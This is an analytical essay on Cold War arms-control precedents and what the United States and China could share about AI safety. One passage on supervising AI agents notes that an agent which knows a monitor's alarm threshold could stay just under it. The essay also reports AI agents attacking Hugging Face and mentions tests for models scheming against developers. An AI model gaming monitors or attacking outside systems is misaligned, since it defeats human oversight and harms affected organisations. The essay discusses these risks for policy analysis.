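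In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye examined what the two sides had learned about five subjects: the destructive power of nuclear weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the kinds of forces needed for deterrence. He found that the degree of learning varied by subject. Nye distinguished simple learning, in which a government finds a better way to reach the same goal, from complex learning, in which new knowledge changes its goals. Moscow's shift on missile defence could have been either. If it gave up its interceptors only to stop a better American system, that was simple learning, because its goal had not changed.

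From the published evidence, I think both explanations are partly right, in that the American programme gave Moscow a motive and years of conversation among scientists gave Soviet officials a ready-made argument for a ban.

Delegates also learned things from the formal talks, sometimes about their own side. American delegates recalled that a Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, complained to one of them that the Americans were discussing Soviet weapons in front of civilians on the Soviet delegation, who were not supposed to know such details. The Soviet military had kept this information from the foreign ministry that was negotiating over the weapons. Diplomats negotiating about AI may likewise know little about what companies in their own country are building.

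### A warning agreement made during talks on limits

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. According to the State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, the idea came from early sessions of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Both delegations were worried about accidental war, so they set up two working groups, one on warnings after a nuclear incident and the other on improving the hotline. The groups finished about eight months before the negotiators working on missile limits.

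The agreement has several practical duties:

| Subject | What each government promised |
|---|---|
| Its own safeguards | To maintain and improve them "as it deems necessary" |
| A possible accidental or unauthorised detonation | To notify the other immediately if it could create a risk of nuclear war, and to try to make the weapon harmless |
| Unidentified objects on missile-warning systems, or interference with those systems | To notify the other immediately if this could create a risk of nuclear war |
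| Planned missile launches beyond its territory towards the other country | To give notice in advance |

Under the promise about safeguards, each country judged its own precautions and did not have to describe them. American officials discussed sharing the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but this agreement did not require it. The United States and the Soviet Union could therefore promise to report accidents without learning how the other side prevented them.

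This only partly supports the plan to start with practices. The governments agreed on accidents more easily than on limits, as Kimmel and Sheehan would expect. But they did so while negotiating limits, and those larger talks brought together the officials, experts and political attention that made the accident agreement possible. There is no way to tell whether two governments with no plan to limit anything would have reached the same agreement. The record shows that governments can negotiate limits and still reach more modest agreements.

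### Naval officers who kept meeting

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped into each other, and aircraft from both countries made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks on these incidents in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The navies negotiated in two rounds and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the 1972 summit that also produced the missile limits.

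The agreement sets rules for how commanders behave when their forces meet, but it does not limit how many ships or weapons either country has. Commanders must not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, drop dangerous objects near them or shine lights at their bridges. Each navy has to warn the other, usually three to five days ahead, of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints go through naval attachés, and delegations meet every year to review them.

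Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel, who led the Americans at the first review in May 1973, told his team to avoid boasting, take no interest in secrets, and admit to themselves that the Russians might sometimes be right (Winkler 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*). The delegations then extended the rules to merchant ships. Winkler says the number of incidents fell substantially over the first decade. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that they were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

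Winkler is a naval historian who admires the agreement, Lehman had an institutional stake in it, and neither gives a yearly count. Relations between the two countries also improved in the 1970s, which could explain part of the fall. Naval officers still used the agreement after relations got worse, which makes the case for it more persuasive.

In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American officials accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The chief of naval operations considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. M.J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued that if the Americans postponed it, the Soviets might accuse them of breaking the agreement and demand to renegotiate it. He also argued that the review was the place to complain about violations. According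 to Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, Cifrino won the argument and the delegation went to Moscow.

The Americans protested the invasion of Afghanistan by declining lavish social events outside the capital. This offended their Soviet counterparts, who kept pointing out that their navy had not taken part. The agreement also helped in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard and Soviet ships harassed American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The Americans complained under the agreement's procedures and the harassment stopped, according to the admiral commanding the US Pacific Fleet.

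In 1985 the Soviets cancelled the annual review meeting after the Pentagon cut its social and informal parts. The Pentagon was protesting because a Soviet sentry in East Germany had killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, and Moscow had neither apologised nor compensated his family. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea* reported the cancellation, though both governments said they wanted another date. An editorial in the same paper, *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*, blamed Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger for removing the informal contacts.

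A limited protest inside the talks worked in 1980 but led to the loss of a session in 1985, so even small penalties carry some risk. Still, the talks recovered. The U.S. Naval Institute notes gaps of several years in the reviews, but the two navies met again in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

Edward Melanson, a captain who served on the American delegation, thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement partly because it set the navy apart as the one Soviet service that dealt directly with the Americans. An institution with its own stake in a dialogue will defend it at home. No institution yet has such a stake in the US-China AI dialogue, which trade officials run.

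Design alone does not guarantee that the talks survive. In January 1998 the United States and China signed a maritime agreement that the Federation of American Scientists lists beside the Soviet one. Godek and Elmgren take the consultations it set up as their model. China cancelled those consultations, along with other talks, in 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the two militaries did not hold them again until April 2024. The Chinese navy either valued the meetings less than the Soviet navy had or lacked the power to protect them.

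### A test ban that avoided the hard part

The 1963 test ban is the best-known early limit. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. American, British and Soviet ministers signed it that August, less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement and nearly nine years before the missile limits. The final negotiation took less than two weeks.

The talks had begun in 1958. On 31 March that year, the Soviet Union said it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. The three countries rushed through a last round of tests, then held a moratorium for nearly three years while they negotiated. According to *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), uncertainty about verifying a ban, domestic pressure to resume testing, and each side's wish to look better in public undermined the moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September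 1961.

An earlier limit on nuclear testing had no agreed verification and collapsed, but negotiators had used that time to learn which explosions they could detect from a distance. Kennedy settled for a partial ban in 1963 because Khrushchev resisted inspections on Soviet territory. Each country could already detect atmospheric tests with its own instruments. The treaty did not cover underground tests, which were harder to distinguish from earthquakes.

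The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, a major public worry, but did less to slow the arms race. A Soviet negotiator recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that countries went on testing intensively underground, with no limit on the size of the explosions. People who want quick AI limits can cite the treaty as proof that governments can act before they trust each other, but the negotiators moved quickly by leaving out underground tests, which they could not check and which designers then relied on to build new weapons.

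The Washington-Moscow hotline may have contributed little to the partial nuclear test ban, even though it came first. The two governments agreed to both less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and fear of another crisis gave each a reason to want them. An AI accident that frightened Washington and Beijing could similarly produce a limit and a warning system within weeks of each other, whatever order officials had planned.

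The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, in January 1967, during what American diplomats called a "controlled" freeze in relations over Vietnam. Neither country had such weapons in orbit to give up. Foy Kohler, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the Soviet Union pursued the treaty because it could not afford an arms race in space. If Kohler was right, the treaty required a shared interest in saving money but not a shared theory of deterrence.

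### A limit signed before the experts could measure it

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a harder case for both sides of the AI debate. In March 1974 the American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in principle to ban underground tests above some level. An American delegation went to Moscow for what the US government called technical discussions and returned five weeks later with a treaty. It limited tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in July, but it did not take legal effect until December 1990.

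Edward Ifft, deputy to the chief American negotiator, thinks the talks moved quickly because the political goals were clear and the negotiators had the authority to make decisions. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, he describes scientists from both countries going to blackboards during formal meetings to argue their case. The experts were learning and writing a limit in the same meetings, much as the proposals to draft AI commitments in parallel would require.

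Seismologists could not precisely measure an explosion from thousands of kilometres away. They estimate its size from the waves it sends through the earth, but the same bomb produces stronger or weaker waves in different rock. The treaty therefore required each side to disclose the yields and locations of past tests and the geology of its test sites, so that scientists could calibrate their instruments. But this exchange would begin only after both countries had ratified the treaty.

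Both governments promised in 1976 to observe the 150-kiloton ceiling in the meantime. American critics, often through leaks to newspaper columnists, soon accused the Soviets of cheating. American seismologists had not allowed enough for the hard rock at the Soviet test site, which made explosions there look larger than they were. British scientists corrected for it better and got lower estimates, which experts eventually accepted. The data exchange might have settled the dispute within months, but it required ratification, which the accusations helped to prevent.

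Progress resumed after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. That October the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov told an American colleague that Moscow would let foreigners place seismometers around its main test site in Kazakhstan. Cochran, then at the Natural Resources Defense Council, was already promoting such a project, and scientists set about organising it outside official channels, according to an account he co-wrote. Formal negotiations on better verification opened in November 1987, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

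The governments then agreed to measure each other's explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists monitored an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans monitored a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The American method used a cable in a second hole drilled near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it travelled towards the surface, and the wave's speed revealed the size of the explosion. Both sides were satisfied with the results. They completed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force six months later.

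Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said that meeting American nuclear physicists had mattered more to him than the measuring procedures. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes him and traces later cooperation between the two countries' weapons scientists to the experiment. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos National Laboratory, told the laboratory's magazine that the experiment taught him the need to cooperate in nuclear science. The scientists' cooperation later helped secure Soviet nuclear material as the Soviet Union collapsed.

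These are good arguments for joint technical work, but the experiment could not have happened under Brezhnev. The Center itself calls it a product of the thaw that followed Gorbachev's rise. The political change gave scientists access to each other's test sites, and they then used their measurements to answer an objection that had blocked the treaty for years.

The limit had some value even before 1988, because a crude limit can stop the largest breaches even when experts cannot check its exact boundary. Ifft says it is still unclear whether either country exceeded 150 kilotons by accident or on purpose. But the Soviet Union had carried out at least 24 tests above that level from 1972 to 1976, including three of more than a megaton. American instruments might not have distinguished a 150-kiloton explosion from one of 200 kilotons, but they would have detected another megaton test.

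The case is a reason to exchange AI test methods before an agreement is finished. For example, if Washington and Beijing signed an agreement setting a threshold for dangerous biological knowledge but shared their test questions only after ratification, officials could spend years arguing over a score they would have understood had they seen the questions.

### One session with Beijing

The US-China talks on nuclear weapons are a closer precedent than the US-Soviet ones, but they offer very little evidence of learning. On 6 November 2023 Mallory Stewart, the State Department's assistant secretary for arms control, met Sun Xiaobo, head of the arms-control department at China's foreign ministry, for the first such talks since the Obama administration. The Americans asked for more openness about China's growing arsenal and suggested practical steps to reduce risk. The following spring, they complained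 that Beijing had given no substantive answer.

There was no second session. On 17 July 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was holding off on another round because American arms sales to Taiwan had spoiled the political atmosphere. The State Department objected that China was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while other parts of the relationship were in dispute.

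The arms sales may have been the whole reason, or just a convenient one. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 500 nuclear warheads in 2023, while the United States had several thousand. Beijing had long said that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut theirs first, and disclosing the number and location of weapons exposes a small force more than a large one. Talks that began with American requests for transparency therefore offered China little that it wanted. Kimmel's point about parity applies to China as it did to the Soviet Union in 1967.

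Beijing still took some cooperative steps that suited it while the talks were suspended. In September 2024 China gave the United States advance notice before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, which resembles one of the duties in the 1971 accidents agreement. Two months later Biden and Xi made their Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But the officials who would have explained doctrine, safeguards or warning systems to each other had met only once, so nobody knows whether they would have learned anything from more meetings.

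### Talks that history forgets

Governments rarely sign a treaty without meeting first, so a historian who starts from a famous treaty will almost always find earlier meetings, whether or not they helped cause it. The historian can also easily overlook talks that led nowhere. The Soviet examples all come from one relationship, and the same fears and leaders influenced many of them, so they are not independent trials.

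McDonnell deliberately included failures. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each superpower let the other photograph its territory from the air, so that both could see that neither was preparing a surprise attack. The plan, known as Open Skies, would have exchanged information without limiting weapons. The Soviets rejected it within two weeks. They regarded it as spying, and they had more to lose, since foreigners could already learn a great deal about the United States from newspapers and maps. So sharing information is not always a smaller concession than accepting a limit. If Chinese laboratories publish less about their safety tests than American ones, Beijing could see an offer to share everything equally in the same way.

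In the Vienna talks on troop levels in central Europe, more than 15 years of discussing data did not build the political will to make cuts. The talks opened in 1973 and ended in 1989 without an agreement. For much of that time NATO wanted both sides to agree on how many troops the Warsaw Pact had before either side withdrew any, and the two alliances never settled the figure. The talks that replaced them took under two years to produce a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, after Gorbachev had begun to withdraw forces.

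McDonnell compares Open Skies and the test moratorium with a success, the US-Soviet understanding on nuclear sharing in NATO that opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He concludes that cooperation lasts longer when neither side expects to gain much over the other, leaders think in the long term, and cheating is hard to hide. He also advises governments to separate possible areas of cooperation from other disputes. Three cases from American policy cannot prove a general rule, but they suggest that the subject of a negotiation matters at least as much as its place in a sequence.

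His conditions fit warnings about AI accidents fairly well, because neither country gains much if the other stays silent about a runaway agent. They fit a cap on training poorly, because each side fears falling behind, companies plan only months ahead, and neither government has shown that it could detect a secret training run. By that measure, the two governments should expect to agree on warnings before they agree on a cap, even if they start discussing both on the same day.

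In the table, the years run from the first serious talks to the first agreed limit.

| Case | Conditions set | What the sides exchanged | Years until a limit | Did the talks survive a crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Skies, 1955 | None | Nothing | No limit planned | Moscow rejected the plan within two weeks |
| Test ban, 1958–63 | Moscow resisted inspections on its territory | Arguments about how to detect tests | About 5 | Yes, though the moratorium collapsed in 1961 |
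| Hotline, 1963 | None | Urgent messages | No limit planned | Yes, leaders used it in 1967 |
| Missile talks, 1967–72 | Moscow linked them to Vietnam and the Middle East; Nixon later sought help over Vietnam | Views on missile defence; rules for accident warnings | About 5 from Glassboro, 2.5 from the opening session | Washington postponed them in 1968; they survived the mining of North Vietnam's harbours in 1972 |
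| Incidents at Sea, from 1972 | None | Complaints, warnings and yearly reviews | No limit planned | Yes in 1980 and 1983; Moscow cancelled the 1985 session |
| Threshold test ban, 1974–90 | Data exchange had to wait for ratification | Joint measurements in 1988, then test data | Under 1 to signature, about 16 to legal force | Both sides kept their promise to observe the ceiling in place, despite accusations of cheating |
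| US-China nuclear talks, 2023–24 | China objected to arms sales to Taiwan | General views at one session | None reached | No, China suspended them after eight months |

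## What rivals can share about safety and security without giving away capability

Years before the 1971 accidents agreement, American officials told the Soviet Union about *permissive action links*, the coded locks they used inside their own nuclear weapons. The arming circuit will not work until someone enters the right code, so a thief or an officer acting without orders cannot set the weapon off. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, when it kept many weapons in Europe, close to allied troops.

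The United States also shared the basic design of its nuclear weapon locks with Moscow. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give two reasons why this was possible. Both countries would benefit from preventing an accident that might start a war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Soviet engineers who understood the idea could build a lock from their own parts, without an American code or a drawing of an American warhead.

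### Locks, laboratories and know-how

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that this kind of help becomes harder as the technology becomes more complex. An engineer can explain a simple device with a diagram, but a complicated one depends on *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people pick up by working beside someone who already has it. Weapon designers from the two countries have to work together to pass it on, and the more closely they work, the more they may reveal about the weapons. A government may therefore refuse to help its rival, even though helping would make its own citizens safer.

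By the 1990s, the American locks had become much more sophisticated, and teaching another country to build them could have meant discussing how a warhead worked. Washington was reluctant to help China with them. But in the same decade, scientists from the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites and began working together, largely on guarding plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* describes more than two decades of joint work on modern security and accounting systems.

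Complexity can't be the whole explanation. After 1991 Russia was short of money and no longer Washington's declared enemy, while many American officials suspected China of spying on their laboratories. The subjects also differed. A fence, a radiation detector or an inventory of plutonium containers reveals little about how to design a bomb.

The United States did work with China on those less sensitive subjects, though less than with Russia. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China came late to nuclear power and civil nuclear security and was "eager to learn". In 2011 the two governments agreed to set up a nuclear security centre with training facilities and laboratories for testing equipment, which they opened outside Beijing five years later. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction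 with China*, describe a separate Stanford programme that worked with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020, partly on security against nuclear and radiological terrorism.

Rivalry has since derailed the official work on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a Washington non-profit. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

For any AI safety measure, the nuclear cases suggest asking whether an engineer could use it from a written description, and whether explaining it would reveal how to build a stronger model.

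### Ranking AI safety work by risk

Bucknall and 21 co-authors, among them Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, looked at four kinds of technical safety work on which countries had begun to cooperate or prominent people wanted them to. They judged each kind against four risks:

- Joint work might make everyone's AI more capable. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models safer and also more useful.
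- It might help one rival catch up with the other.
- It might expose other secrets. To estimate how an AI system could attack a power grid, experts may have to describe the grid.
- It might give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | Makes everyone's AI more capable | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
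|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols (written procedures and standards) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification (ways to check claims about AI) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations (tests of a model's abilities and safety) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure (shared software and computers) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

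None of the sixteen ratings is higher than moderate, but they are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has measured how much information leaks from such projects. The researchers also left assessing the benefits for later work. That gap matters most for protocols, which they consider safe largely because protocols record what all the parties already know. If so, the recipient learns little from them. Sheehan hopes Americans could help Chinese testers improve where they are behind, which would require telling them something new.

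A shared testing protocol can be valuable even if it teaches neither side anything new, because testers in both countries who follow the same steps can interpret each other's reports. But whoever writes the protocol may design it to favor their own side. Bucknall and colleagues note that governments and companies have used international standards to advance their own interests, sometimes at others' expense. Cai Cuihong's objection to frameworks that Washington writes alone reflects the same concern.

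Each row also covers very different work. Testing a model for biased or false answers involves few secrets, while testing its skill at cyberattacks may involve many, so negotiators would have to consider one practice at a time.

### Test methods

To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, experts need questions, a procedure for asking them, and ways to bring out the model's full ability. Sharing better tests would help a rival notice a dangerous ability before releasing a model, but it could also help the rival develop that ability, because a good test gives developers a score to improve.

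Techniques for getting a model's best performance are especially sensitive to share. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this technique is useful in testing, and that developers have since added it to the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A laboratory that discovered a similar technique today and explained it to a rival as a safety measure would also be helping the rival improve its models.

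The questions can also reveal secrets. For example, a question about the step where amateurs usually fail to grow a pathogen reveals which step that is.

A written protocol could cover much of the procedure, including how many attempts the model gets, whether the testers switch off its safety filters, who marks the answers and how to check that the model didn't see the questions in training. Each country would write its own questions. Britain and Singapore have already developed general testing software, called Inspect and Moonshot, and Bucknall and colleagues think platforms of this kind expose little. Early trials suggest that testers can run an evaluation in a sealed computing environment that keeps their data private.

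### Test results

Test results show a rival whether a developer's precautions work, but some also show how capable the model is. Suppose a model refuses 98 percent of requests for help with a nerve agent, but answers 80 percent of expert chemistry questions correctly with its safeguards off. The first result describes the safeguards, while the second warns of misuse and also shows what the developer has achieved.

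Once a company releases a model, outsiders can gather much of this safety information themselves. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduces Concordia AI's monitoring platform, which tracks models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the platform's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

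Test results from unreleased models are more useful as a warning than results from released ones, but disclosing them reveals more about capability. The two sides could agree on a protocol under which each says which dangers it tested for, whether the model passed, and what the developer did if it failed, without giving the score. A "pass" would mean little until both sides knew what the test required, so it would make sense to exchange test methods first.

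### Responding to accidents

If an AI agent begins attacking computers outside its developer's network, someone has to notice, cut off its access, cancel any passwords it has obtained and save the records. A company that knows how another handled such an attack can improve its own response plan without making its models more capable.

A company that explains how it responded to an attack exposes its weaknesses. If its engineers took two days to notice the attack, a hostile reader learns how long an intruder might have. Publishing the explanation only after fixing the weakness removes most of this danger. Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had attacked it in July, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later wondered aloud what would have happened if it had not. He called for "100x more transparency in AI", according to a Bloomberg Opinion column by Catherine Thorbecke.

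Accident plans are well suited to a written protocol, which could specify who has the authority to shut a system down, which records to keep and what engineers must check before restarting it. When to alert the other government is a separate matter for the incident channel.

Ding's point about tacit knowledge still applies, because people learn to handle an emergency partly by practising. Xiao Qian's suggestion of "joint or parallel" exercises, which AI Safety in China reports, offers a way to get that practice. In a parallel exercise, each country could work through the same invented accident at home, on its own systems, and then the two could compare decisions.

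### Watching AI agents

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, for example by running programs and sending messages. Developers monitor agents with software or people who look for suspicious actions and can stop them. Rivals could tell each other which kinds of behaviour to watch for and how soon a person should step in.

Sharing the exact settings of the systems that supervise AI agents would be a mistake. If an alarm sounds after an agent deletes 100 files, anyone who knows this can have the agent stop at 99, and an agent that has read the rule might stop there on its own. A protocol could cover what to record, how long to keep the records and who can stop an agent, while keeping the thresholds secret. Bucknall and colleagues think that cooperating on tests of these supervision systems carries less risk than cooperating on tests of the models. Such tests examine the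 supervision system, so they need not reveal what the model can do.

After OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly in China, the country's main AI standards body drafted a guide to using it safely, from installation to removal. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the national cyber emergency centre also issued separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. American engineers could compare this guidance with their own practice before any meeting.

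### Protecting weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Two governments that want to keep powerful AI from criminals and terrorists therefore have an interest in the security of each other's models.

Bucknall and colleagues would keep each company's defences confidential and share only general standards and research. Experts might agree, for instance, on how security hardware should connect to AI systems, or on how an outsider could confirm that the weights are safe without seeing them. Countries have done something similar with encryption, agreeing on international standards while keeping their own implementations secret. A protocol could today include a simple rule that two employees must approve any copy of the weights.

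But each government has to worry that the other will steal its models. If American engineers helped a Chinese company close a security hole, American spies could no longer use it, and the Chinese might pick up hints about holes in American companies. Permissive action links created less conflict, since neither superpower was counting on stealing the other's warheads.

The two countries also have different amounts to protect. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report that treats Chinese AI as a national security threat, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release formidable systems with open weights. Anyone can download those models, so weight security matters to these companies mainly before release. It would matter more if Beijing or a developer decided to hold back a dangerous model, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

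### What each country does now

Leading American companies publish frameworks describing the dangers they test for and how they will respond. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller versions as American and European compliance deadlines approached. It concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It praised Anthropic's tests of whether models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers.

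Outside testers can study a model through an online interface without receiving its weights. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave some testers this kind of access to early versions as well as the final candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The access on offer included versions with the safety filters off and a "helpful-only" version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. A company is unlikely to offer a Chinese agency the same access.

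The government's own role is less settled, because no agency is clearly responsible for evaluating models. The Asia Society reports that an executive order in June 2026 began a classified process for evaluating cyber risks, but that taking part is voluntary. American delegates could probably describe published company methods to Chinese officials far more freely than anything from that process.

In China, companies can submit models to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. CAICT held a round of safety tests in June and July 2026 and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In earlier tests, it found that most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China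 #24* reports that CAICT also acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies also signed safety commitments in December 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and 13 Chinese companies have signed commitments on agents. In early 2025, leading institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) presents as a counterpart to foreign bodies.

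Practice appears to lag behind these promises. Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading developers had published safety results with any release in the past year. This is limited evidence, because the count would include a company that published once but not one that tested every model and published nothing. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) suggests the lag may be because Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, and regulators still concentrate on information security and political content. Several people its researchers met in China also argued that American chip restrictions leave laboratories with fewer resources for testing.

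If these accounts are right, an equal exchange will be hard to arrange. Americans know more about testing for catastrophic dangers, the most sensitive subject, while Chinese regulators know more about running a national testing system, which they can explain at little risk. Washington might see this as a poor bargain unless it valued safer Chinese models for their own sake.

### What unofficial experts have exchanged

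In a May 2024 report, Concordia AI counted eight unofficial or semi-official AI dialogues since 2022. In semi-official talks, known as *Track 1.5*, officials attend in a private capacity. A later Concordia count, which Kimmel cites, lists 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West. The two counts may cover different kinds of meeting, so they do not show how fast the number has grown.

The public results of these dialogues are mostly joint statements, research suggestions and definitions, like those from the Tsinghua-Brookings meetings. Western and Chinese scientists who met in Venice recommended research on how to verify claims about AI systems. Many participants would not know the details of an unreleased model, which makes such meetings safer but limits what anyone can learn from them.

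Scientists also exchange a good deal through ordinary research. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers have no foreign co-author. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI beside contributors from British and American institutions. According to AI Safety in China, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations used the International AI Safety Report in its May essay to argue that AI capabilities were advancing quickly. Shared assessments can therefore reach Chinese policy debates without any government disclosing a secret.

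### When knowing more makes a race worse

A rival could use what it learns to build better AI. It might also react badly to learning how close the race is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this second risk with a simple mathematical model.

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution also determines the chance of disaster. At 0.7, for example, the chance is 30 percent.

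The teams in the model also differ in *enmity*, which is how much they mind losing. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 considers it as good as its own.

The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams. A capability range of 0 to 2 means skill matters a lot. With a range of 0 to 0.5, cutting precautions matters more.

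| Enmity | Capability range | Disaster risk if neither team knows any capability, even its own | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0% | 72% | 35% |

When a race is close, knowing each other's capabilities can be harmful. Suppose enmity is 1 and the teams learn that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If the leader takes full precautions, its score (capability minus precautions) is 0.5, and the second team can win by cutting its own precautions to just under 0.7. The leader then has to cut its precautions too, but it can stop at 0.3, because the second team could beat that only by abandoning all precautions, which would make disaster certain. The leader wins with a 70 percent risk of disaster. If it had been ahead by 1 or more, it could have kept every precaution.

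American and Chinese developers look more like the first pair. Seth Center says the best Chinese companies are only a few months behind, and *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) also says the gap has narrowed substantially.

The last row of the table is an exception. When teams don't much mind losing, even a small lead that both can see lets the leader keep its precautions, while fear may lead a team that can't see its rival to cut them. Enmity also matters in the first two rows. If talks revealed both sides' capabilities but halved the enmity, the risk would fall from 33 to 23 percent. Brundage and Werner want Washington to reassure Beijing that it doesn't intend to use AI to undermine the Communist Party's rule, because they think fear of this could lead Beijing to cut corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build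 trust.

The model covers what teams know about capability, but not a team's uncertainty about how careful its rival is, which Sheehan wants the talks to address. A second example, with invented numbers, can show the difference.

Developers A and B are each about to finish a powerful model. Safety tests take three months. A tested model has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and an untested one has a 30 percent chance. A values its own safe success at 100, B's at 60 and a disaster at 0. A thinks it is equally likely to be level with B or six months ahead, and that B is equally likely to test or skip testing. If both finish together, each has an even chance of being first. When the two are level and both test, A's expected value is 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60), or 76.

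| What A learns | A's expected value if it tests | If it skips the tests | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77 | 66.5 | Tests |
| The two are level | 59 | 63 | Skips |
| The two are level, and B tests | 76 | 70 | Tests |
| The two are level, and B skips | 42 | 56 | Skips |
| B tests, but nothing about who is ahead | 85.5 | 70 | Tests |

When A learns that B is level in the race, it drops its tests, because it might lose to an untested model. It will go back to testing if it is more than 70 percent confident that B will test too. Sheehan thinks officials could gain that kind of confidence over several meetings.

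Information about safety doesn't always help. If the Americans discovered that a Chinese developer skipped its tests, they would have more reason to skip their own. Strong enmity can also lead a developer to skip its tests even when it is certain that its rival is testing. In a level race, A would do this if it valued B's success at 40 instead of 60.

Washington and Beijing cannot return to the first row, where A knows nothing, because each can already study the other's released models. Each knows roughly how close the race is, but much less about how carefully the other tests its unreleased models. In that position, describing test procedures and accident plans is more likely to slow the race than to speed it up, if both sides have good practices to describe and keep the scores of unreleased models secret. But a developer that skipped its tests would have a strong reason to claim it had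 run them, so each side would still need a way to verify what the other reports.

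## Counting missiles and counting AI

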